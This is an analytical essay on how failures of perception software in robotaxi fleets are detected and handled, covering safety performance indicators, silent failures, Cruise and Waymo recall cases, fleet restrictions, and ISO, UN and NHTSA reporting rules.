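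Another approach is to predict the detector's misses. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used everyday photographs in which a detector found 64.3 per cent of the people. Rejecting photographs that looked unfamiliar raised this only to about 65 per cent. Rejecting photographs flagged by a monitor trained on the detector's known misses raised it to 84.5 per cent. Most of that advantage disappeared in unfamiliar material, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, where the trained monitor averaged 34.2 per cent and the best unfamiliarity method 32.8. These were not driving images, but the result suggests that a monitor trained on old failures may be weakest on new kinds of failure.

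Good benchmark results are also weak evidence that a detector will flag ordinary objects in odd combinations. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 study, describes five common driving benchmarks as containing animals, unusual vehicles, boxes and debris. The worker with the stop sign on a loose pole would not look unfamiliar in the way those objects do. A developer can still use a moderately accurate detector to choose 1,000 encounters a day for reviewers to search for unknown conditions, as long as the developer does not treat a low score as evidence that perception worked.

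### The argument that some failures stay silent

A sceptic can argue that field monitoring will miss the worst conditions however many signals the developer adds:

1. Proxies react to inconsistency between frames or between sensors.
2. Some conditions make all channels fail consistently.
3. Such failures leave no proxy signal.
4. They therefore surface only through outcomes such as collisions, through reports from outside the company, or when someone labels the recordings afterwards.

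The first premise is accurate for broken tracks, flicker and sensor disagreement. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor with rules about confidence and consistency in 100 difficult scenarios. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures that the perception software had not signalled. In one of these, the confidence score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames and then recovered. In the two failures the monitor missed, the software confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The study attributes these misses to a gap in the rules, but a developer can write a rule about statues only after someone has discovered the problem. Takeovers and unfamiliarity scores are exceptions to the premise because neither requires inconsistent output. However, driverless vehicles have no one to take over, and unfamiliarity scores work poorly when the software misses an object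 completely.

The second premise is plausible, though nobody knows how often it holds. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) describes fog, rain and unfamiliar places as global but consistent changes in the sensor data. These changes need not make every sensor fail at once, and training is a more likely cause of shared failures. If the labelling policy left out people lying on the road, the camera, lidar and radar networks could all learn to treat them as background. Koopman mentions an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

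The third premise requires the failure to last for the whole encounter. A pedestrian usually becomes easier to detect as the vehicle approaches, and a track that first appears at 15 metres is itself a sign of a failure. In Antonante and colleagues' simulated deer crossing, the camera and lidar agreed on a wrong result for only a few metres. A larger network that processes the recording offline may also find the pedestrian, unless it was trained on the same labels. The premise therefore holds only for failures that persist at every distance and also occur in the offline software.

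The conclusion holds for that group. Suppose one condition causes 100 such failures a year in the fictitious fleet. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a collision, the company will learn of the condition from a collision about once in ten years. People outside the company might report a vehicle that passed too close, but someone on the pavement has no reason to complain. Reviewers who check 1,000 random encounters a day see 0.5 per cent of the total, so they would come across the condition about once in two years, if a person can recognise it in the recording. Random review is a slow way to measure the rate of a rare failure, but it is the only one of these methods that does not depend on harm or a complaint.

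Defenders of field monitoring can reply that many conditions first appear in milder, inconsistent forms. Thin fog comes before dense fog, and a small mirror hides less of a person than a large one. If each silent failure came with ten milder cases in which the track broke off, the condition would produce 1,000 broken tracks a year, about 7 per cent of the 14,600 that the fleet's limit allows. That would be enough for reviewers to notice if they sorted the broken tracks by circumstance.

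The reply is weaker for conditions that do not vary in degree. For example, the system may miss every object of a class that labellers left out. Developers can test the reply in their own fleet. Whenever a collision, a complaint or a random review reveals a new condition, they can search older records for broken tracks or disagreements under that condition. If most of the conditions had produced earlier signals, reviewers should examine existing signals more closely. If few had, the developer should shift effort from reviewing alarms to reviewing random samples.

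### Releasing a vehicle in order to learn

Testing cannot find every condition, so a developer has to release the vehicle with some uncertainty. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in which only operation at scale can resolve the uncertainty, even though that uncertainty makes operation at scale hard to justify. They propose a positive trust balance, under which the developer may release a vehicle when the evidence supports an expectation of acceptable safety, even if the margin of error still includes unacceptable outcomes. The decision has to rest on as much validation as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from the field through SPIs, and a strong safety culture.

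In one illustration, a developer has collected 100 million miles of road data. A kind of event that happens on average once per 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the data. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be absent, and an event of one of those 18 kinds will occur every 5.4 million miles on average. The developer would not know about them at release and would have to learn about them from operation.

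Koopman and Wagner set strict conditions for this approach: developers must respond to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for several fatal crashes, and must not lower their initial standards on the grounds that updates will fix the problems later. The approach is convincing where near misses are common and visible. Silent failures weaken it because they can hide near misses too, so the promised feedback would have to include random review.

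The strongest objection is that pedestrians do not agree to take part in this learning period, and those whom the datasets omitted, perhaps wheelchair users or people with hand carts, face the greatest risk of becoming the example from which the developer learns. Koopman (2024) asks about risk shifting onto vulnerable populations and notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department took place in the Tenderloin, an economically distressed district. Without the mileage driven there, this figure cannot establish a higher incident rate, but it shows why a city-wide average does not answer the objection. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman therefore treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point.

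Supporters of early release reply that delay also leads to deaths if automated vehicles crash less often than human drivers. The people most exposed to unknown conditions may not benefit from that lower crash rate.

Small pilot fleets, which Koopman and Wagner include in their approach, reduce the exposure. Suppose people with mirrors make up 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the developer needs ten such encounters to recognise the problem and then 60 days to fix it. The full fleet of 1,000 vehicles collects the ten encounters in 5 days but has about 120 more before the fix arrives. A pilot fleet of 20 vehicles takes 250 days to collect them but has only two or three more before the fix. With either fleet, ten people with mirrors encounter a vehicle that may not detect them before the developer recognises the problem.

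## How perception failures in deployed fleets have come to light

Robotaxi companies rarely publish their indicator data, so the best public evidence of how they discover failures comes from recalls. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, with a description and a chronology. Recalled robotaxis seldom need a workshop visit. Waymo, for example, described its February 2024 recall notice as a way to tell the public about a software update it had started to deploy in December 2023.

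Public records cover nine cases at Cruise and Waymo from 2023 to 2026 in enough detail to compare them. Not all are perception failures, since the software can perceive objects correctly and still mispredict where they will go or make a bad planning decision.

### The Cruise pedestrian crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while it pulled over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an investigation that Cruise commissioned, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

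| Seconds from impact | Event | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman and the other car are on paths that may cross | Predicts both paths but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her | Continues at about the same speed |
| −2.0 | She is still in contact with the other car | Drops her track, then classifies and tracks her intermittently |
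| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.3 | | Classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | | Detects "occupied space" and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi starts to pull over with her underneath | Briefly detects her legs after the impact but does not classify or track them |
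| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good | Has reacted to a spinning wheel, not to a person |

The software had tracked her for 36 seconds before it dropped the track. It then braked for an unidentified obstacle, too late to make much difference. Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the contact. Its investigators found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman classifies the case as one of functional insufficiencies, as defined in ISO 21448.

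The problem was clear immediately after the Cruise collision, as remote assistants in Arizona connected to the vehicle within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened. People had also raised wider concerns about how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians. When NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks later, it cited two crash reports and two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

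Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes three weeks of searching historical driving data and running simulations to find out how often the problem could recur. Cruise estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

Cruise stopped its driverless operations on 26 October and had an update running in its supervised test fleet by 2 November. The update changed how the vehicle recognises and responds to a collision, so that it would have stayed where it was after the impact. The recall did not change the tracking that had lost the woman before the impact. Cruise could have searched the same historical data to find how often the tracking lost a pedestrian at close range without a collision.

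### A pole, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. Its perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists three further conditions for such a collision: the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the pole stood in the vehicle's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would avoid.

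The system apparently registered the pole but scored it wrongly, so this perception error was not a false negative in the usual sense. The proxies described earlier might all have missed it, because the pole's track could have been continuous, its class stable, and its position consistent across sensors. Detecting the error would have required an indicator that checked the score itself, for instance by comparing it with a later human judgement of whether the vehicle could safely drive into the object.

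Waymo started to deploy new software eight days after the collision, and by 6 June all affected vehicles had both the software and a corrected map. The company's response to collisions with chains and gates took much longer. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions. Waymo released the last of a series of software improvements on 7 November 2024 and finished deploying it on 26 December, about two years after the earliest of these collisions.

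Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions either to how the system detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, without giving the share of each. Waymo adds that its internal safety processes had already identified the problem and that software updates were in progress when NHTSA began its investigation. This may well be true, but Waymo had identified a pattern of collisions, so its processes caught the problem only after damage had occurred.

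A missing road edge can be added to a map, whereas a chain across a driveway is thin, may hang at any height, and has to be distinguished from harmless objects. The difference in speed therefore does not imply a difference in effort. Still, 16 minor collisions over two years gave the developer many more chances to notice the problem than a single collision with a pole did.

### People and objects hidden from view

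Two other cases depended on what the software assumed about something it could no longer detect. One is the articulated-bus crash that Koopman and Widen describe, in which a Cruise vehicle hit the bus in March 2023 at about 16 km/h (Cruise, *Why we do AV recalls*). The bus had pulled out in front of the vehicle, and its rear section then hid its front section. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear along, although the bus was slowing down.

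Cruise calls this a prediction error, while Koopman and Widen blame the tracking software. Either label is defensible, because the assumed position of the hidden front half was both a prediction and an entry in the object list. A software release had introduced the fault to the fleet 70 days before the collision, and Cruise replaced the software two days after the collision.

In the more recent case, on 8 May 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped at an intersection as instructed by a police officer directing traffic. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car website AutoSpies, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the vehicle moved off and collided with another car. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the view of the officer was temporarily obstructed and gives the update's completion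 date as 6 November, six months after the crash.

Waymo's error was a perception failure if the software dropped the officer's track while the officer was hidden, and a planning failure if the track survived but the planner ignored the earlier instruction. The news reports do not show which happened. Cruise's software had kept outdated information about a hidden object, while Waymo's vehicle acted as if a valid instruction had lapsed. Making the software retain information about hidden objects for longer would therefore not, alone, prevent both errors.

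### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for such entries, of which only the first is a perception error: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

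The 13 entries are not all independent. One took place on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May, so a developer who counted each group as one incident would have three. An earlier prediction failure in Phoenix also caused related collisions. In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle and the software expected it to move differently (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024)). The second collision adds little evidence about how common such trucks are, but it shows how quickly a fleet can repeat one mistake.

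Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June, a few days after it resumed freeway driving. Its vehicles then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that one vehicle had also tried to drive around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Waymo filed another recall and was still working on a remedy in November. It is unclear how many of the October and November entries began with a perception error.

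### School buses and a rising event rate

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on its school bus recall, contains the clearest account of a developer finding a problem through monitoring before anyone was hurt. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 8 km/h for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The company writes that it identified this event through field monitoring. In October, its engineers analysed an increase in the rate of such events and found the cause.

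A software release in August had changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes treated itself as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on. The feature for giving way to priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before. Perception was not the main problem, because the vehicles had stopped or were stopping for the buses.

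Waymo started to deploy a fix 44 days after the first known event and finished 12 days later. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

Information came from news media and a school district as well as from monitoring. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo vehicle driving around a school bus in September, and that NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a media report. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, later cited a letter in which the Austin school district documented 19 illegal passings. Waymo's chronology makes it plausible, but does not prove, that engineers would have found the cause without this publicity.

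Outside counts also exceeded Waymo's. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that, by 5 December, the Austin district knew of 20 incidents and the Atlanta district of six. Waymo's 12 were citations that it attributed to one particular cause, whereas the districts counted any illegal passing they knew about. At least one of the Austin incidents happened after the fix, and the NTSB is investigating others from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it was in place. Engineers found a real cause by investigating the rising event rate, but they probably did not find every cause.

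### How the nine cases compare

The table also includes a case from San Antonio, where a vehicle on a road with a limit of 64 km/h detected flood water but only slowed down. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists one event, on 20 April 2026. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) mentions another on 4 April, when someone had to pull an empty Waymo vehicle out of high water elsewhere in the city. Times run from the first known event to the start and end of deployment.

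| Condition | What the system perceived | Type of failure | How it came to light | Known events before or during the fix | Time to the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian thrown into the lane (Cruise, 2023) | An obstacle, then a side impact | Perception, with prediction errors | Collision | 1 | 31 days or less, test fleet only |
| Utility pole (Waymo, 2024) | An object with a low damage score | Perception, with a map error | Collision | 1 | 8 to 16 days |
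| Chains and gates (Waymo, 2022–2024) | Varied | Perception or response | Collisions | 16 | 23 to 25 months |
| Construction zones on freeways (Waymo, 2026) | Missed some signs and zones | Perception or planning | Unclear, no collision listed | 13 | 66 to 79 days, with later recurrences |
| Hidden police officer (Waymo, 2026) | The officer, until traffic intervened | Perception or planning | Collision | 1 | About 4 to 6 months |
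| Articulated bus (Cruise, 2023) | Both sections, then only the rear | Prediction or tracking | Collision | 1 | 2 days |
| Pickup towed at an angle (Waymo, 2023) | The truck, with the wrong expected motion | Prediction | Collisions | 2 | 9 to 32 days |
| School buses (Waymo, 2025) | The bus | Prediction and planning | Field monitoring, according to Waymo | At least 13 | 44 to 56 days, with later recurrences |
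| Flooded road (Waymo, 2026) | The water | Planning | Vehicle swept away | 1 or 2 | Restrictions the same day, final remedy pending |

Collisions revealed six of the nine problems, and the loss of a vehicle in a flood revealed another. Field monitoring revealed one, if Waymo's account is right. Nobody has published how Waymo learned of the first entries into construction zones. Its safety committee reviewed them within nine days, which suggests internal monitoring, but a police report or a call from a road crew could also have prompted the review. No complaint is known to have been the first sign of any of the nine problems, although complaints and news reports helped to start federal investigations.

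The pattern is worse for perception alone. Both of the mainly perceptual failures came to light through a collision, as did two of the three that may have been partly perceptual. None of the recall reports describes a developer noticing a rise in broken tracks, flicker or disagreement between sensors and tracing it to a new condition. An indicator demonstrably helped to explain only one problem, passing a stopped school bus, which a vehicle can record when its perception works.

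Older cases fit the same pattern. The Tempe crash and the Pony.ai crash both revealed their causes only after the impact.

### What the public record leaves out

These counts do not show that indicators are ineffective, because public records overrepresent failures that caused harm, and developers seldom publish problems that an indicator helped them catch internally. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, and according to the California State Assembly briefing, there were 927 reports in the 12 months before June 2026. But a developer who finds that its system loses track of wheelchair users too often can retrain the detector and release the new version without public notice.

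The effect can make collisions appear to reveal most problems when indicators actually reveal most of them. Suppose the developer of the fictitious fleet discovers 20 dangerous conditions in a year, 18 through indicators and 2 through collisions. If both collisions lead to recalls but only one of the other 18 conditions becomes public, outsiders will see three cases and conclude that collisions revealed two-thirds of the problems, when the true share is 10 per cent. The nine cases are therefore compatible with a developer whose indicators find most dangerous conditions and with one whose indicators find almost none.

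Even problems on open streets can go unrecorded if they cause no crash. According to the Assembly briefing, the California DMV knew of immobilised vehicles only through social media and the news. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority estimated that it had heard about only a fraction of the stops. Most reports concerned late-night hours, when few people were around to notice, and many witnesses would not think to call the emergency number.

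Silent failures can be missing from the developer's own files as well as from public records. A low number of recalls may therefore mean that perception works well, that the developer catches problems early, or that nobody has noticed its failures.

Fleet size also affects which failures come to light. Waymo's recall over the towed pickup covered 444 vehicles, while its November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the vehicles drive similar distances on similar roads, the larger fleet will encounter a rare condition about ten times as often as the smaller one. The cluster of recalls in 2026 therefore does not prove that the software got worse. Waymo also accounts for most of these cases, but this does not show that its perception is worse than that of other companies, most of which have driven far fewer miles without a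 driver.

An independent assessor could avoid much of this selection bias by asking the developer for every dangerous condition it has confirmed since launch, including those it fixed in routine releases. For each, the assessor would need the date of the earliest event in the stored data, the date someone recognised the problem, and the signal that revealed it. The assessor could then measure the share of perception problems that indicators revealed before any collision, though only among problems that someone has found.

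## What happens after a threshold is crossed

An SPI violation shows that a claim in the safety case is false, but the fleet is usually still on the road when the developer detects the violation. The developer then has to decide how much to restrict the vehicles while engineers look for the cause.

### From the alarm to a repaired fleet

Suppose that worn camera lenses double the fictitious fleet's late tracks from 2 to 4 a day, as in the earlier example. The developer would go through these steps:

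1. Confirm the data. Reviewers check the late tracks behind the alarm, and engineers rule out a change in what the vehicles record.
2. Estimate the added risk. If one late track in 1,000 leads to a collision, two more a day add one collision in about 500 days. If the additional ones all involve people who are crossing, with a risk of 1 in 50, they add one in 25 days.
3. Find the cause. The additional failures occur at night, on vehicles with old lenses.
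4. Restrict operation until the repair is ready.
5. Repair the fleet. Workshops replace the lenses, and the developer shortens the maintenance interval.
6. Revise the safety case and its indicators. The old argument assumed that lenses last longer than they do. An indicator for image contrast could reveal wear before it delays tracks.

The developer may have to take the fourth step before the third, because the cause can remain unclear for weeks.

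For the second step, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) proposes fault trees, which are diagrams that show how causes combine into a hazard, with a target or estimated frequency for each cause. The developer can enter the frequency observed on the road and recalculate the risk of a collision.

Failures continue during all of these steps. The cumulative-sum chart with a limit of 7 takes about seven days to raise the alarm when the failure rate is twice the permitted rate. The fleet has about 28 late tracks in that time instead of 14, and about 40 instead of 20 during a ten-day inquiry. If the repair then reaches the vehicles at a steady pace over 30 days, the fleet has about 90 more late tracks instead of 60. The inquiry therefore accounts for about 20 of the 64 additional failures and the repair period for about 30, so the developer could prevent more of them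 by speeding up the repair than by shortening the inquiry.

The acceptable length of an inquiry depends on fleet size. With 1,000 vehicles, the 20 additional failures during the ten-day inquiry lead to about 0.02 collisions on average. With 100,000 vehicles, there would be 2,000 additional failures and about two collisions over the same period.

### The ladder of restrictions

Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of restrictions, from larger safety margins, such as a lower speed, to geofences (digital boundaries around the permitted area) and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. Wagner and Carlan give examples of routes a developer might avoid, including school zones, bike lanes and densely populated areas.

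A lower speed helps because the vehicle needs less distance to stop. With the response time and braking assumed earlier, it needs about 40 metres at 50 km/h and about 18 metres at 30 km/h. A track established at 25 metres is therefore too late at 50 km/h but early enough at 30 km/h. An indicator that uses 40 metres at every speed would not show this benefit.

The table shows four restrictions applied to the fleet with worn lenses. It is based on the assumptions that driving more slowly at night makes half of the night's late tracks timely, and that unlit streets account for half of the night encounters but three-quarters of the night failures.

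| Restriction | Encounters a day | Late tracks in ten days | Permitted in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Lower speed at night | 200,000 | 24 | 20 |
| No unlit streets at night | 180,000 | 16 | 18 |
| No driving at night | 160,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Whole fleet grounded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, lowering the speed is not enough. Avoiding unlit streets brings the fleet back within its limit but reduces its encounters by a tenth. The developer can choose this restriction only after learning that the failures occur in the dark. Until then, only a general restriction, such as a lower speed everywhere or grounding the fleet, is sure to apply wherever the failures occur.

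The developer also has to check that the restriction works. If night driving is the problem, a fleet that drives only by day should have about 2.4 late tracks in three days. If the cause doubles failures by day as well, the fleet should have about 4.8. The chance of six or more is about 4 per cent in the first case and about 35 per cent in the second, so three days are too short to distinguish the two reliably.

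Grounding the fleet prevents further failures, but it also stops the collection of data on whether the repair worked. If a repair reduced the night rate from 8 late tracks per 100,000 encounters to 3, the whole fleet would collect enough night encounters to detect the change in about three days, while 50 vehicles with safety drivers would need about two months. Replaying stored recordings is a faster way to test a software repair, but recordings made with the old lenses cannot be used to test new ones.

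Grounding vehicles, like delaying their release, may cause harm if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that developers still have to work out a response process that weighs availability against safety.

### Monitoring the monitoring

Ratiu and colleagues set out an argument pattern, a reusable outline, for the claim that SPIs keep a safety case valid throughout a product's life. It has three legs:

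- Define: the SPIs cover the safety case well enough, and the developer keeps them up to date.
- Collect and analyse: the fleet reports violations dependably, and engineers analyse them in time.
- Respond: the developer updates the safety case and its SPIs, the operation of the fleet, and the system itself.

The paper then lists 11 challenge claims that would undermine the argument if true. Some concern coverage, such as the claim that a safety case is too large for SPIs to cover every part. Others concern the response. A leading indicator may not leave enough time to act before someone is hurt, engineers may not identify the cause precisely enough, and the repair or restriction may not prevent further harm.

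Ratiu and colleagues propose eight meta-SPIs, which monitor how well the SPIs work, to find out whether these objections apply to a particular fleet. The table gives six of them, with examples from the fictitious fleet.

| What the developer looks for | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur, but no lower-level SPI reports a violation | The SPIs give no early warning | A vehicle hits a pedestrian while broken tracks stay below 40 a day |
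| The same violation recurs before engineers have analysed the last one | The team cannot keep up, so the fleet needs immediate restrictions | A second alarm for late tracks arrives during the inquiry |
| Engineers find no conclusive cause | The system needs better diagnostics | The records do not include the age of the lenses |
| Violations continue after the response | The response does not work | Late tracks stay at 4 a day with new lenses |
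| Higher-level violations still come as a surprise after an update of the SPIs | The new SPIs do not predict better | Image contrast stays normal while late tracks increase |
| Violations continue under a restriction | The fleet needs tighter restrictions, possibly grounding | Late tracks exceed the limit by day as well |

The first meta-SPI reacts only after a loss. It also needs its own threshold, because a safety case permits some losses. Even if every claim held, late tracks at the permitted rate would cause a collision in the fictitious fleet about every 16 months. A developer who treated every collision without a prior violation as proof that indicators were missing would raise false alarms.

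The second could also mislead. If the developer reset the chart after the first alarm and the failure rate stayed doubled, the next alarm would come about seven days later. A ten-day inquiry would then often count as a sign of an overloaded team, even if the engineers were working at a reasonable pace.

The fourth would have been useful in Waymo's cases involving closed freeway lanes and school buses, where violations after the software fix were a reason to question the fix or the diagnosis behind it.

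The pattern is a conceptual proposal. Ratiu and colleagues did not test it on a fleet, and they left validating the meta-SPIs to future work. There is also little public evidence from companies about whether it works in practice. Schubert and colleagues assume that companies follow defined processes when they select performance indicators, but they know of no public ones.

### What ISO documents ask of the operation phase

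Under ISO 21448, the developer may have to reconsider the risk when field monitoring reveals new conditions. However, the examples of recorded events in the 2022 edition are reactions by the vehicle or driver, not perception errors. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, vehicles with higher levels of automation may also need a data recorder.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, supplements ISO 21448 and applies more directly to perception networks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires monitoring during operation and emphasises the need for response mechanisms when a risk becomes unacceptable. Developers should also derive new safety requirements from insufficiencies found in operation.

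A modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to service. This protects the fleet from a hasty repair that introduces new errors, but temporary restrictions have to last longer as a result.

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the specification with software that checks whether a vehicle is inside its operational design domain. They allow one false classification in ten hours of operation. This number comes from their example, so a developer cannot cite it as an ISO limit.

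### The UN regulation

The United Nations is about to introduce binding duties for countries that apply its vehicle regulations. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement of draft Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. It will not enter into force for countries that object or choose not to apply it.

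Manufacturers will have to operate an audited safety management system, monitor performance continuously and report on it, according to UN News (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that they must submit a safety case, report "critical and significant occurrences" and equip vehicles to record safety-relevant performance data. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. Field monitoring is therefore more important than it would be if vehicles had to pass a fixed perception test.

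The duty to report occurrences does not require manufacturers to report every perception error. If a vehicle passes a pedestrian it failed to detect and no incident follows, the manufacturer may have no occurrence to report. The details of reporting are also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance with reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, and its meeting records list a vote as expected in March.

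In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding leading safety performance indicators in the next phase of the work. A Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested candidate indicators on SHRP2, a collection of recordings from human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a measure where guessing would score 0.5, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.832.

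These results support using both measures to identify dangerous driving. They provide little evidence about perception, because an automated vehicle cannot calculate either measure for a pedestrian missing from its object list.

### The US crash-reporting order

The main federal reporting requirement in the United States is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the order's third amendment in April 2025, and it took effect on 16 June 2025. In 2026, the agency sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* to reinstate the collection of reports for three years, with modifications.

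The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists death, transport to hospital and air bag deployment among the outcomes that trigger a report. A perception error alone does not trigger one. The fictitious fleet would have less than one collision a year from its permitted 730 late tracks, so the reports could not show NHTSA whether the claim about timely tracks holds.

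Like crash reports, California's newer reports on system failures and hard braking need not include perception error rates. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring after deployment among the possible chapters, and NHTSA plans to accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

### Who sets the threshold

UL 4600 lets developers choose their own limits for perception errors. Because a violation can lead to restrictions and repairs, a developer has a financial reason to choose a limit that the fleet will rarely exceed.

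An assessor would easily notice if the developer of the fictitious fleet doubled the limit from 1 to 2 late tracks in 100,000 encounters. A change in what counts as a late track or an encounter would be harder to notice. Suppose the fleet has 4 late tracks a day, and half of them start between 30 and 40 metres from the pedestrian. If the developer changed the required distance from 40 to 30 metres, the count would fall to 2 a day without any repair. The developer could also halve the failure rate by counting 200,000 more encounters a day with people far from the road, whom the perception system almost never tracks too late.

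Either change may be legitimate. For example, a shorter distance makes sense if the vehicles now drive more slowly. The assessor therefore needs the reason for each change and the results for the same stored encounters under both the old and new definitions. If the fleet meets its limit only under the new definition, the improvement comes from the change in definition.

Wagner and Carlan recommend basing the acceptable level of risk on industry practice, regulations and society's expectations. They repeat Koopman and Wagner's warning against low initial standards. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which sells help with safety cases, so they have a commercial interest in thorough ones. Under their advice, the developer still has to turn a general risk target into a limit for late tracks.

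Regulators could define some of the events themselves. The European Commission's October proposals include objective, measurable criteria for reportable occurrences and would formally link monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval. Clearer criteria are needed because, according to a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and some units and calculations are undefined. Companies could interpret such a rule differently without intending to mislead.

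### Comparability and confidentiality

Some objections to common reporting rules concern whether the numbers are comparable. *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Marsh, 2026) argues that the order's definition of a crash is too broad because it includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. Marsh, who heads a company called Robo Shepherd, proposes standardised definitions and categories. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports considers mandatory reports essential to oversight. The two positions are compatible because NHTSA could collect reports of all crashes and have companies sort them into common categories.

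Perception is harder to compare because systems differ in design. Japan has asked the UN working group to examine end-to-end systems. Such a system uses a single network for the whole driving task and may produce no object list, in which case a regulator could not require its developer to count broken tracks. Japan also notes that the causes of accidents in these systems are difficult to trace, which would make it harder to choose a narrow restriction after a violation.

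Developers also want to protect commercial information. Under the US order as it stood in January 2023, companies could claim confidentiality for three items: the software or hardware version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash (Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023)). Outsiders would need these details to link a crash to a perception error in a particular version.

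The objection has some merit, since detailed error rates for each sensor could reveal a system's design and weaknesses. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data, which could allow regulators to see more than the public does. A regulator could then confidentially examine a developer's definitions, limits and changes, and publish only whether the fleet stayed within its limits. It could also compare each fleet with its own earlier results, so companies would not need to use the same perception indicators.
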